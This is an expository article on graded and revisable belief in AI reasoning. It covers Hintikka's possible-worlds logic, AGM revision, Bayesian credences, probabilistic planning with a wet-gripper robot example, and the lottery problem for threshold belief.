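# Graded and revisable knowledge and belief in AI reasoning

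## Knowledge and belief as yes-or-no attitudes

Epistemic logic is the branch of philosophical logic that studies knowledge, belief and related attitudes. Its modern form goes back largely to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, and computer scientists have worked on it alongside philosophers since the 1980s. The classical version treats knowledge and belief as all-or-nothing attitudes, which an agent either has toward a statement or lacks, with no degrees. The main alternative comes from probability theory and uses credences, or degrees of belief, which are numbers from 0 to 1 for how likely an agent takes a statement to be.

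Artificial agents usually act on information that is incomplete and sometimes wrong. Some therefore claim that an AI system that makes plans, changes its beliefs and checks statements needs attitudes richer than "knows" and "does not know", ones that come in degrees and that the system can take back. How far this claim holds depends on the task and on how much yes-or-no attitudes can already do, which critics sometimes underestimate.

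### Possible worlds

A possible world is a way things might be that settles every statement under discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who wants to feed the hens, but only if there is no dog in the yard. The statements "there is a hen in the yard" and "there is a dog in the yard" can each be true or false, so there are four worlds: hen and dog, hen only, dog only, and neither. Suppose there is a hen and no dog. The hen clucks all the time, the dog never barks, and Zoe has sharp ears but cannot see the yard. She hears clucking, so she can rule out the two worlds without a hen, but not the world with both a hen and a dog.

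Hintikka used this picture to define knowledge. An agent knows that *p*, written K*p*, exactly when *p* holds in every world that the agent cannot rule out. Zoe has two worlds left and both contain a hen, so she knows that there is a hen. Only one contains a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog. The definition also applies to statements about her own knowledge. In each of her two worlds, the same two worlds are open to her, so she knows that she knows there is a hen, and she knows that she does not know whether there is a dog.

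Philosophers accept some of the principles that follow from this definition more readily than others. The least disputed is that knowledge is factive, meaning that one can know only what is true. This holds in the model because Zoe's information never excludes the actual world, so whatever is true in all her open worlds is true in fact. Another principle, closure, is that an agent who knows *p* and knows that *p* implies *q* also knows *q*. Suppose Zoe also knew that the dog never enters the yard while a hen is in it. That would remove the world with both animals, leaving only the hen-only world, so she would know that there is no dog in the yard.

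A logical truth holds in every world, so by this definition Zoe knows every logical truth, including theorems that no mathematician has proved. Logicians call this awkward consequence of closure logical omniscience, and treat it as an idealization. The principles about self-knowledge are more contentious. Hintikka rejected the principle that an agent is aware of everything it does not know, and the philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that someone can know something without knowing that they know it, at least where knowledge rests on slightly inexact observation.

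Belief works the same way, except that the worlds that fit an agent's beliefs need not include the actual one. Suppose now that the dog is in the yard, but a neighbour has wrongly told Zoe that it is at the vet. The only world that fits her beliefs is the one with a hen and no dog, so she mistakenly believes that there is no dog in the yard. Belief is therefore not factive, although it is still closed under logical consequence. Logicians usually require it to be consistent, which here means that at least one world must fit the agent's beliefs. If none did, every statement would hold trivially in all the fitting worlds, and Zoe would believe everything, including contradictions.

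Neither definition allows for degrees. Rendsvig, Symons and Wang (2023), in *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, quote Hintikka's remark that the concept of knowledge involves "a dichotomy of the space of all possible scenarios" into those compatible with what one knows and those incompatible with it. The world with the silent dog prevents Zoe from knowing that the yard is safe, whether the dog visits once in ten years or sleeps there every night.

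### Belief sets

The model above describes an agent at one moment. The theory of belief revision deals with how beliefs should change. Its dominant version is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, which is a list of accepted sentences that contains everything that follows logically from them. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where K now stands for the belief set instead of the knowledge operator, and Cn adds all logical consequences. A belief set is normally infinite. For example, if it contains "Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*", it also contains "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", and so on.

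No real reasoner stores such a list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) reports the philosopher Isaac Levi's interpretation, in which a belief set contains what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent has drawn the conclusions. Each belief set corresponds to exactly one set of possible worlds, those in which all its sentences are true, and accepting more sentences leaves fewer worlds.

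The AGM model has three operations. Expansion adds a sentence and its consequences. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest. Revision adds a sentence and gives up whatever must go to keep the set consistent. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, adapt an example in which an agent accepts that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots, and infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal. The agent then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. It has to give something up, but logic alone does not determine whether that should be John's birthplace, Pedro's, or the claim that they are compatriots.

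One would expect the agent to drop the belief it holds least firmly, but a belief set doesn't record how firmly each belief is held. Friedman and Halpern give a smaller example in *Belief Revision*. An agent accepts both *p* and *q*, and then learns that at least one of them is false. It should presumably keep the one it trusted more, but its belief set is the same whether that was *p* or *q*. The usual AGM reply is to put the missing information into the revision operation, for instance as a ranking of sentences by how reluctantly the agent would give them up. Friedman and Halpern accept this for a single change but find it inadequate for a series of changes, because learning something may alter the ranking, and there is then no reason to use the same operation again. One therefore needs to describe the agent's whole epistemic state, which includes the belief set and everything else that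 determines what the agent believes now and how it would change its mind.

According to *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* (Lin, 2022), Levi and William Harper first proposed several axioms of belief revision within the theory of credences, as rules for changing what an agent is certain of. Later authors reinterpreted them as rules for all-or-nothing belief. AGM's postulates for rational revision descend partly from that work.

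### Plans that must succeed in every world

One standard definition of success in AI planning also uses sets of worlds. A planning program receives a starting situation, a goal and the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. If the starting situation is uncertain, the program can work with the set of worlds that are possible starting points. A conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from each of those worlds, without any observation along the way.

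Smith and Weld (1998), in *Conformant Graphplan*, illustrate conformant planning with the bomb-in-the-toilet puzzle. One of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in the toilet disarms it. There are two possible worlds, one for each location of the bomb. Dunking one package works in only one of these worlds, but dunking both packages works in both, so that is the conformant plan. Smith and Weld then change the puzzle so that each dunking clogs the toilet and a clogged toilet cannot take another package. Now only one package can be dunked, and the bomb may be in the other, so no conformant plan exists.

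This answer is correct under the definition, and the guarantee is useful. A doctor who cannot tell which of several diseases a patient has may look for a course of drugs that treats them all. It can be easier to sterilize an instrument than to find out whether it is already sterile. But suppose the first package is ninety-nine times as likely as the second to hold the bomb. A sensible person with one usable toilet would dunk the first package. Smith and Weld's planner does not represent likelihood, and by the conformant standard this plan fails, just as doing nothing does.

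*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander 2017) gives a longer example. A father must collect his daughter's birthday present from one of two post offices, but he does not know which one has it. He plans to go to the first office, try to pick up the present, go to the second, try again, go home and wrap it. Two worlds are possible at the start, and two remain possible after the first attempt, one where he has the present and one where it is at the second office. After the second attempt he has the present in both, so the two worlds merge into one. He can therefore know before leaving home that the plan will succeed.

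The plan is wasteful because the father goes to the second office even if the present was at the first. A contingency plan, which branches on what the agent observes, would send him straight home in that case. Bolander notes that a bare set of worlds cannot represent the difference between what the father cannot tell while planning and what he still will not be able to tell at the counter. Epistemic logic can, because it records separately which worlds an agent could distinguish on the spot. This lets the agent represent more about its own knowledge without using degrees.

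### Credence and Bayes' rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a person who is 80% confident in a statement as having a credence of 0.8 in it. Bayesians treat credence as the basic attitude and hold that a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability. This means that if exactly one world on a list is actual, the agent's credences in those worlds are never negative and add up to 1. The credence in a statement is then the sum of the credences in the worlds where it is true.

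Bayesians also hold that an agent that learns only *B* should change its credence in *A* to P(*A* | *B*), the conditional probability of *A* given *B*. This is the probability of both *A* and *B* divided by the probability of *B*. Suppose Zoe has the following credences before she listens at the yard wall. The numbers are invented and reflect a suspicion that hens avoid the dog.

| World | Credence before listening | Credence after hearing clucking |
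|---|---|---|
| Hen and dog | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Hen, no dog | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Dog, no hen | 0.3 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0 |

At first her credence in a dog is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. She learns from the clucking that there is a hen. Her credences in the two worlds with a hen added up to 0.5, so she divides each by 0.5 and sets the others to zero. Her credence in a dog falls to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer from other probabilities, which are often the ones an agent has. It states that P(*A* | *B*) = P(*B* | *A*) × P(*A*) / P(*B*). If there is a dog, the probability of a hen is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Multiplying this by the earlier credence in a dog, 0.4, and dividing by the probability of a hen, 0.5, gives 0.2 again.

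In Hintikka's terms, Zoe still knows about the hen and still does not know about the dog. Her credences also represent a yard without a dog as four times as likely, on her evidence, as a yard with one.

### Graded and revisable

Being graded and being revisable are separate improvements on classical knowledge. An attitude is graded if an agent can hold it towards a statement to a greater or lesser degree, and revisable if the agent can withdraw it when new information arrives. The bomb planner lacked degrees, whereas the trouble over Massaguassú mainly called for a way to withdraw something. All four combinations of the two properties occur.

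Hintikka's knowledge is neither graded nor revisable. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an agent that commits itself to knowing something commits itself to holding the same attitude whatever it may learn later. The model with Zoe behaves in a similar way. New information can only remove worlds, and if there is a hen in both of her open worlds there will be a hen in whichever of them survives. (Her knowledge that she does not know about the dog is different, since one look over the wall would end it.)

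An AGM belief set can be revised but is not graded. A sentence is either in the set or not, and revision can remove it. Some later versions of the theory protect a core of beliefs that no new information can remove, because real agents appear to have such beliefs.

Credences that change only by conditioning on what the agent has learned are graded but not fully revisable. Zoe's credence in a dog can still go up and down, but her credence in a hen is fixed. It became 1 when she heard the clucking, so the worlds without a hen went to 0, and multiplying and dividing cannot raise a 0. If she later finds that the neighbour was playing a recording and the yard has no hen, she must divide by the probability of there being no hen, which is 0, so the result is undefined. Friedman and Halpern describe the underlying assumption that observations count as knowledge, so an agent never observes anything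 that contradicts an earlier observation. That may be acceptable where sensors are reliable.

To have both properties, an agent must be able to learn something without becoming certain of it. Zoe might hear a muffled noise and raise her credence in a hen from 0.5 to only 0.9. She can then use Jeffrey's rule, a generalization of conditioning, to adjust her other credences to match. Because no world's credence drops to zero, later evidence can lower her credence in a hen again. Friedman and Halpern sketch a related picture in which an agent weighs an observation against its existing beliefs. For example, a scientist who thinks that heavy things fall faster drops a thick textbook and a very light novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. One trial will probably not change the scientist's mind. Friedman and Halpern also mention a way to keep ordinary conditioning, by treating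 the sensor's reading as the observation and the state of the world as something the agent infers from it. Zoe would then be certain that she heard clucking, but only fairly confident that a hen made the noise.

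## Why an agent that acts needs degrees of belief

Wang (2026) writes in *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic* that AI increasingly needs formal ways of representing belief that are "graded, revisable, and computationally meaningful". That sentence does not define the last term, but it presumably means that a computer must be able to work out what such a representation implies in a reasonable time.

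Wang makes the claim in a survey of related work and does not argue for it at length, supporting it with three papers from 2025 that get one sentence each. One treats knowing how to do something as a matter of degree, another deals with revising probabilistic beliefs, and the third with verifying programs that act on their degrees of belief when their actions and sensors are unreliable. These papers show that researchers can build graded and revisable formalisms, but showing that AI systems need them takes an argument about what the systems have to do.

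In Wang's main example, an attacker wants to learn a sensitive fact about someone, such as which disease they have, and assigns three candidates probabilities of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. In the classical logic of knowing a value, the attacker does not know the disease, because more than one candidate is still possible. The same is true of an attacker whose probabilities are 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21, although that attacker is much further from the answer. Anyone responsible for the patient's privacy would want to tell these two situations apart.

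### The wet gripper

The need for degrees of belief is easier to see when an agent has to choose between actions. Suppose a robot has to pick up a glass, and its gripper may be wet. It drops the glass with probability 0.9 if the gripper is wet and 0.05 if it is dry (the numbers are illustrative). Dropping the glass carries a penalty of 10. The robot can also dry the gripper first, which always works and carries a penalty of 1.

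The expected loss of an action is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. If the robot dries the gripper first, it loses 1 and then has a 0.05 chance of losing another 10, so the expected loss is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5. If it grasps at once, the expected loss depends on its credence *w* that the gripper is wet. The probability of a drop is 0.9*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*), so the expected loss is 10 times that, or 0.5 + 8.5*w*.

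At a credence of 0.3, grasping at once has an expected cost of 3.05, compared with 1.5 for drying the gripper first, so the robot should dry it. At 0.1, the expected cost of grasping falls to 1.35, so the robot should grasp at once. The two options are equally good when 0.5 + 8.5*w* = 1.5, which gives a credence *w* of about 0.12.

In both cases the gripper is probably dry. An agent that merely believes "not wet" has the same belief in both, so it cannot dry the gripper in one case and grasp at once in the other. If it acts on that belief, it grasps at once, and when the probability that the gripper is wet is 0.3, its expected loss is about twice what it should be. Withholding belief does not help either, because "it may be wet" is also true in both cases.

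A rule that the agent should believe "not wet" only when its credence in "wet" is below 0.12 works for the glass, but that threshold depends on the costs of dropping the object and drying the gripper. If the robot is holding a vase worth 50, the break-even credence falls to about 0.024. At a credence of 0.1, the robot should then dry its gripper, at an expected cost of 3.5 instead of 6.75. Under such a rule, it would need a separate belief for each price, such as "dry enough for a glass" and "dry enough for a vase". A long enough list of these beliefs would carry the same information as a credence.

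### Plans that may fail

The conformant standard, which requires a plan to work in every possible world, does worse here than in the bomb puzzle. The robot's best option is to dry its gripper first, but it will still drop the glass one time in twenty. A planner that accepts only guaranteed plans will therefore never pick up the glass. Learning more about the starting situation would not help, because the 0.05 risk remains even when the robot knows its gripper is dry.

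Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, changed the definition of success for this reason. Their planner takes a probability distribution over starting situations, a goal, a probability threshold, and actions whose effects depend partly on chance. It looks for a plan whose probability of reaching the goal meets the threshold. In the example, drying and then grasping succeeds with probability 0.95. Grasping at once succeeds with probability 0.865 if the credence in "wet" is 0.1, and 0.695 if it is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot may grasp at once in the first case but not in the second.

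Their work also introduced the "slippery gripper" problem, which became a standard test for planners of this kind. In the version in *Probabilistic Planning via Heuristic Forward Search and Weighted Model Counting* (2011), the goal is to end up with a clean gripper holding a painted block. A pickup works with probability 0.95 if the gripper is dry and 0.5 if it is wet, and drying works only 80% of the time. A robot that starts with a credence of 0.3 that its gripper is wet can lower it to 0.06 by drying once and to 0.012 by drying twice. This raises the probability that a single pickup works from 0.815 to 0.923 and then to about 0.945. So if the threshold is 0.9, the robot should dry its gripper once, and if it is 0.94, it should do so twice. With only an all-or-nothing belief that the gripper is wet, or that it may be, the robot could not work out when to stop drying.

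Thresholds and expected cost both need probabilities, but a threshold requires less from the designer, because nobody has to assign a cost to a broken glass. The planner then ignores such costs, however. With a threshold of 0.6, it could choose to grasp at once at a credence of 0.3, even though drying first would halve the expected cost.

### Checking first

Degrees of belief also matter when the agent can gather information before it acts. If the robot has a perfect moisture sensor that adds no cost, it can dry the gripper only when the gripper is wet, which gives an expected cost of 0.5 + *w*.

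| Credence in "wet" | Grasp at once | Dry first | Check, then decide | Saving from the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.585 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 3.05 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 8.15 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

The saving is the difference between checking and the better of the other two options. If the check costs 0.5, it is worth making at credences of 0.1 and 0.3, but not at 0.01 or 0.9. The same two worlds are possible in every row, so an agent that knows only which worlds are possible must check in all four cases or in none.

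Real sensors make mistakes. Suppose the sensor gives the right reading nine times out of ten, whether the gripper is wet or dry. Its readings then save about 0.59 at a credence of 0.1, but only about 0.41 at 0.3, so if using the sensor costs 0.5, the robot should use it only in the first case. Draper, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *Probabilistic Planning with Information Gathering and Contingent Execution*, extended the planner of Kushmerick and colleagues to such problems by adding actions that produce information, allowing for imperfect sensors, and building plans that use what the agent finds out.

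Because its sensor is unreliable, the robot also needs to be able to revise its beliefs. If it starts with a credence of 0.1 and gets the reading "wet", its credence rises to 0.5. If a second reading, with an independent chance of error, is "dry", its credence goes back to 0.1. If the first reading had made the robot certain, the second could not have lowered its credence.

### What all-or-nothing belief saves

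The gripper robot has two possible worlds to consider, so it can calculate quickly. Most agents face far more possibilities, and the main argument for all-or-nothing belief is that no agent could calculate with all of them.

Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, give the example of Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a rented DVD and can take either of two trains. The express costs $3 and will get him there on time. The other costs $2 but has a 50% chance of skipping his stop, in which case he pays a $5 fine. The expected costs are $3 and $4.50, so he takes the express. This calculation ignores the possibilities that the fares have changed, that the train is late and that someone will mug him. If he also considers a 0.0001 chance that the scanner rejects his ticket and he has to buy another, the expected costs become $3.0003 and $4.5002. His choice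 is the same, but he now has four cases to consider instead of two. Ten such possibilities would give him more than two thousand cases, too many to work through before the shop closes.

Ross and Schroeder note that the decision theorist Leonard Savage accepted that agents must sometimes treat uncertain outcomes as certain. They add that an agent can't always calculate first whether this simplification is worth making, because that calculation would need simplifying too. The agent must therefore be automatically disposed to treat some uncertain statements as true. On their account, believing something consists at least partly in having such a disposition.

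Staffel's *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* gives a smaller example. You want to know how likely it is to rain during a tennis match, but you have forgotten where the match is. Your credence is 0.48 for New York, 0.48 for Boston and 0.04 for Los Angeles, and the probabilities of rain in those cities are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1. The full calculation gives a 0.772 probability of rain. If you simply believe that the match is in New York or Boston, you can average 0.7 and 0.9 to get 0.8, which is close enough for most purposes.

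These examples make a good case for having all-or-nothing beliefs as well as credences, but they do not show that an agent could manage without credences. Renzo takes the fares for granted but still gives the train a 50% chance of stopping, and the tennis fan still averages two probabilities. Staffel thinks that reasoning that mixes beliefs and credences in this way is ordinary, and perhaps the most common kind.

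### Keeping to a plan

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, observe that an agent with unlimited resources might work out at every instant which action has the highest expected utility. A real agent takes time to do this, and the world may change in the meantime. In their design, the agent's existing plans reduce the work. Once it has decided to go to a meeting, it thinks about how to get there and filters out options that would make it miss the meeting. This only works if the agent does not reopen its plans whenever it learns something. A filter override lets it reconsider them when an important problem or opportunity comes up.

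van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, show what can go wrong with a story about a household robot called Bobby. The first version abandons each task when someone gives it another, so its owner never gets any beer. The second puts everything off until the last moment and reaches the shop just after closing time. The third can schedule tasks but not reschedule them, so a long cleaning job makes it miss the shopping, and there is no dinner. The remedy that van Zee and colleagues propose is a logic in which the robot's beliefs and intentions are both yes-or-no and must fit together. Bobby plans to cook because it plans to buy food, and it plans to buy food on the assumption that guests are coming. It does not have to know that they are coming, as long as it does not believe that they aren't. If it learns that they are not, it drops the plans that depend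 on the assumption.

This is a reasonable way to organize a day, and keeping track of what depends on what is probably easier with yes-or-no assumptions than with a probability for each. But the stable thing here is an intention, not a belief, and an agent can use credences to choose its intentions. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, assumes that deliberation in such a system runs on some sort of expected value. Cariani adds that commitment is worth having only if the override uses fewer resources than deliberating, since otherwise the agent might as well deliberate from scratch each time. If deliberation itself uses few resources, the agent doesn't need the filter. The gripper robot compares two numbers and doesn't need this machinery, but an agent that is holding a conversation or finishing a half-written script probably does.

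The assumptions inside a plan need not be beliefs either. *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) distinguishes belief from acceptance, which is taking something for granted in one context but not necessarily in others. Practical pressures can make acceptance reasonable. Bobby might take it for granted that the guests are coming when it buys pasta, but not when it is about to order an expensive cake. If so, planning needs yes-or-no assumptions, but the agent can still keep a credence in each one.

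All-or-nothing belief also suits communication, because people usually give reports and orders without probabilities. A head chef tells an assistant to take the cake out if it is done, and you tell a friend that your bus gets in at six. Some philosophers think the real purpose of all-or-nothing belief is to coordinate with others. But a probability is more useful when the listener has more to lose than the speaker. Suppose the robot with the glass, whose credence in "wet" is 0.1, hands its gripper to a robot that has to lift the vase worth 50. If the first robot reports "not wet", the second will grasp at once, at an expected cost of 6.75. If the first reports 0.1, the second can work out that it should dry the gripper, at a cost of 3.5.

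### Acting on what one knows

Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action*, argue that one should treat a statement as a reason for acting only if one knows that it is true. This rule seems to leave no room for credence. Their evidence is how people criticize each other. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe is negligent, however confident he is and even if the needle turns out to be safe. They also describe a doctor who does the right thing for a bad reason. He carries out an operation that is risky but worth the risk, but his reason is that the patient will not die.

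The rule seems to forbid the gripper robot from doing anything, since it does not know whether its gripper is wet. Hawthorne and Stanley consider a similar objection. A driver with no map or phone comes to a fork and thinks the restaurant is more likely to be on the left. The driver should obviously turn left, despite not knowing that the restaurant is there. Hawthorne and Stanley reply that expected utility still determines what it is rational to do. The driver may not use "the restaurant is on the left" as a reason, but may use "it is probably on the left", as long as the driver knows that it probably is. These probabilities depend on what the agent knows, for instance that three out of five people pointed left.

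In the same way, the robot can grasp at once because it knows that the chance of a wet gripper is only 0.1. So this view moves the degrees from the attitude to its content. The robot has an all-or-nothing attitude to a statement about a probability, but it still needs the probability. On whether agents need degrees, Hawthorne and Stanley are much closer to the Bayesians than their rule suggests.

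Hawthorne and Stanley do disagree with many Bayesians, because they give probability 1 to whatever an agent knows. On their view, someone who knows that the coffee pot is off should not go back to check, even if she left home a bit anxious about it. By the same reasoning, a robot that knows its gripper is dry should grasp the most valuable vase in the world without drying the gripper first. Hawthorne and Stanley can reply that the robot probably does not know this when so much depends on it. But an agent can know only what is true, and a robot cannot always tell whether it knows something. A robot whose sensor has just failed may be in the same internal state as one whose sensor works. They would call the first robot's mistake an excusable breach of their rule. That is a sensible way to judge people, but it is less helpful to a programmer, who needs a condition that the robot can check.

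Other philosophers reject the rule itself. *Must We Act Only on What We Know?* argues that something short of knowledge can justify acting. Gao (2017), in *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)*, points out that scientists properly rely on theories they believe are false when these are good enough approximations for the purpose. A robot does something similar if its planner treats a glass as perfectly rigid.

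### Belief as a default

On a middle view, all-or-nothing belief is a simplification that an agent stops using when the stakes are high. In Ross and Schroeder's example, Hannah tells Sarah that the almond butter sandwich is on the right, and Sarah gives it to a friend without hesitation. If her guest is instead a nephew for whom peanut butter would be fatal, she gives him the tuna sandwich, because she can recognize it by sight. Her evidence about the sandwich on the right is the same in both cases. According to Ross and Schroeder, she can go on believing what Hannah told her while her nephew is there, but she stops relying on it. When he leaves, she can rely on it again without forming the belief again.

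They prefer this to the view that believing something means having a high enough credence for the choices one faces. On that view, someone who is sure that steel is stronger than Styrofoam would stop believing it if she were offered a penny to bet her life on it. It is more natural to say that she still believes it but sensibly refuses the bet.

The gripper robot can work in the same way. Suppose its credence in "wet" is 0.05. For a glass worth 10, grasping at once has an expected cost of 0.925 and drying first costs 1.5, so the robot should treat the gripper as dry. For a vase worth 100, the costs are 9.25 and 6, so it should dry the gripper. Drying first becomes the better choice when the object is worth more than about 23.5. A designer could therefore tell the robot to assume that the gripper is dry, but to look up its credence whenever the object is worth more than 20. Checking the object's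 value takes almost no computation. Cariani similarly suggests that an agent should reconsider a plan when a conflicting prospect is valuable enough on some dimension that the agent can assess with almost no effort.

Switching is harder when the agent's beliefs depend on each other. If it starts to treat a statement as true, its other credences should change as if it had learned the statement. In the tennis example, ruling out Los Angeles raises New York and Boston from 0.48 to 0.5 each. Staffel points out that this adjustment is formally the same as Bayesian updating, which is NP-hard in general. Nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, and such a method would also provide fast solutions to a large family of other problems that have no known fast method. An agent that made all the adjustments exactly could lose most of what it gained by simplifying.

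The obvious shortcut, rounding one credence up to 1 and leaving the others alone, makes an agent's credences incoherent. In one of Staffel's examples, an agent has a credence of 0.96 in *A*, 0.87 in *B* and 0.86 in both together. If it treats *A* as true, its credence in *B* should rise to about 0.9. With the shortcut, its credence in *B* stays at 0.87, and its credences in *A* with *B* and *A* without *B* still add up to 0.96, although it now treats *A* as certain. Staffel concludes that beliefs that simplify reasoning will tend to make an agent somewhat incoherent, and that a rule for managing these beliefs can't be correct if it is so demanding that they no longer simplify reasoning. Kinney, in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, agrees that adjusting all the other credences is as hard as exact updating, and proposes a different account of how beliefs simplify reasoning.

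Probabilistic inference is NP-hard for computers as well as people. Staffel notes that it is hardest when statements depend on several others and many of them are uncertain, and that it gets easier when the agent already knows whether many statements are true. So a machine would also save work by taking things for granted. How much it saves, and whether the resulting incoherence matters, depend on the task. An error of 0.03 in the chance of rain is harmless to someone packing for a tennis match, but an error of that size could change the decision of the robot with the vase worth 100, whose break-even credence is about 0.012.

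Philosophers still disagree about whether this default is what belief is. Wimmer (2021), in *Belief Does Not Entail a Reasoning Disposition*, argues that someone can believe a statement without being disposed to treat it as true in reasoning. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, defend another version of the idea that practical considerations shift a threshold for belief. An engineer can use the default either way, but the robot needs a degree of belief to fall back on when the default is off. If it had kept only "not wet", it could tell from the price of the vase that it should be careful, but it could not work out whether to dry the gripper or run a check.

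An agent can act on a credence without having stored it. Staffel describes a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg that people often construct their confidence when they recall something. When asked for the capital of Iceland, they are surer of "Reykjavik" the more easily it comes to mind. A robot could similarly keep its old sensor readings and calculate a credence from them only when an object is valuable enough to justify the calculation.

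## When a degree of belief is high enough to count as belief

A robot that assumes its gripper is dry until the stakes rise has both a credence and an all-or-nothing belief, so it needs a rule for getting from the credence to the belief. The obvious rule is to believe whatever is probable enough. Stating it exactly requires a logic that can express how probable an agent finds something. In a large lottery with one guaranteed winner, the rule can lead an agent to believe of each ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one will win, and each way of avoiding this conflict has a drawback.

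### Probability operators

The usual starting point is the logic in Fagin and Halpern's *Reasoning about knowledge and probability* (1994), which keeps Hintikka's possible worlds and adds a probability distribution over worlds for each agent at each world. Agents can then assign a probability to a world instead of only treating it as possible (Perry, *Probability in Epistemic Knowledge*). Wang uses a simpler version with only probabilities, in which K^θ *p* holds at a world if the agent's distribution there gives *p* a probability of at least θ.

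After Zoe hears the clucking, she gives 0.8 to the world with a hen and no dog and 0.2 to the world with both. So K^0.8 (no dog) is true of her, K^0.9 (no dog) is false, and K^1 (hen) is true.

Each world needs its own distribution because agents have credences about one another's credences. If the neighbour can see the yard, the neighbour's credence in a dog is 1 in the world with a dog and 0 in the world without one. Zoe is therefore 80% confident that the neighbour is certain there is no dog. A robot deciding whom to ask for information needs estimates like this.

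Closure holds only in a weaker form. If Zoe gives both *p* and "*p* implies *q*" a probability of at least 0.9, she is committed only to giving *q* at least 0.8. In general, if two premises have probabilities α and β, their conclusion is guaranteed only a probability of at least α + β − 1. Self-knowledge can fail altogether. An agent's probability distribution may differ from one world to another, so the agent can have a high credence without being confident that it does.

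### Why probability 1 is not knowledge

Setting θ to 1 does not make belief equivalent to knowledge. Hawthorne and Stanley give probability 1 to whatever an agent knows, but an agent can also give probability 1 to something false. When the neighbour wrongly told Zoe that the dog was at the vet, she may have become certain, with credence 1, that there was no dog. Wang's models allow an agent to give the actual world a probability of 0.

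A designer could require that the actual world always get a positive probability. With finitely many worlds, this makes K^1 factive. With infinitely many worlds, the requirement may be impossible to satisfy at every world. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, the probability of *n* tails in a row is 1/2^*n*, which shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows, so an endless run of tails has probability 0. An agent should be certain that heads will come up eventually, although its evidence doesn't rule out the endless run.

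If all one knows about the size of a lottery is that it is large, the method in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* assigns degree of belief 0 to each ticket holder's winning and degree 1 to someone's winning. If a degree of belief of 1 counted as knowledge, one would know of each holder that they will lose, and also know that one of them will win.

You can also know something when it is improbable, on your evidence, that you know it. Suppose you can tell the position of a clock's minute hand only to within five minutes, and it is at 20 past. You can rule out every position outside the range from 15 to 25 past, so you know that the hand is in that range. You would not know this if the hand were at any other position. At 21, for example, you could not rule out 26. If the eleven positions in the range are equally likely on your evidence, the probability that you know the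 hand is in it is 1/11, or about 0.09. *From Potential to Actual Knowledge* (Wójcik 2025) traces such "improbable knowledge" to models in which one can know something without knowing that one knows it, and redefines the operators to prevent it. Without some such change, one cannot infer from a probability, high or low, whether someone knows something.

### The lottery problem

A threshold is more promising as an account of belief than of knowledge, since a belief need not be true. The Lockean thesis is the rule that an agent should believe any statement whose probability for that agent reaches some threshold. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues point out in *Minimal and Credibility-Limited Iterated Revision of Deductively Closed Lockean Belief Sets* that the threshold must be above one half, because otherwise an agent could believe both a statement and its negation.

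In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, exactly one of which wins, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing. An agent with a belief threshold of 0.95 therefore believes of each ticket that it will lose. The agent is also certain that one ticket will win, so its beliefs are jointly inconsistent, even though any two of them are consistent with each other.

The probability that tickets 1 to 5 all lose is 0.95, which still reaches the threshold, but adding ticket 6 lowers it to 0.94, below the threshold. Each extra ticket lowers the probability by 0.01, the most the rule α + β − 1 allows.

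A larger lottery recreates the problem for any higher threshold short of 1. A thousand tickets are enough for a threshold of 0.999, and a threshold of 1 would rule out nearly all beliefs about the world. The problem also arises without a lottery. A warehouse system may have stored the fact that exactly one of its hundred sensors is faulty, with no record of which one. If it also stores "sensor 1 works", "sensor 2 works" and so on as accepted facts and passes them all to an ordinary theorem prover, the prover can derive a contradiction, and from that any statement.

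### Giving up closure

One response is to keep the threshold and drop the principle that an agent who believes *p* and believes *q* should believe both together. The agent can still believe anything that a single one of its beliefs entails, because the entailed statement is at least as probable as that belief. But it can no longer combine beliefs without checking the result. A theorem prover that uses ten accepted statements in one proof must go back to the probabilities to check whether the conclusion is acceptable, which adds back much of the computation that all-or-nothing belief was meant to avoid.

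With a low threshold, an agent can also reverse one belief after learning that another is true. Suppose a delivery agent has a threshold of 0.6, so it believes anything with a probability of at least 0.6. It assigns a probability of 0.4 to the parcel being at the depot and late, 0.2 to it being at the depot and on time, and 0.4 to it being in a van and on time. The agent therefore believes that the parcel is on time and that it is at the depot, each with a probability of 0.6. If it then learns for certain that the parcel is at the depot, the probability that the parcel is late rises to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and the agent now believes that the parcel is late.

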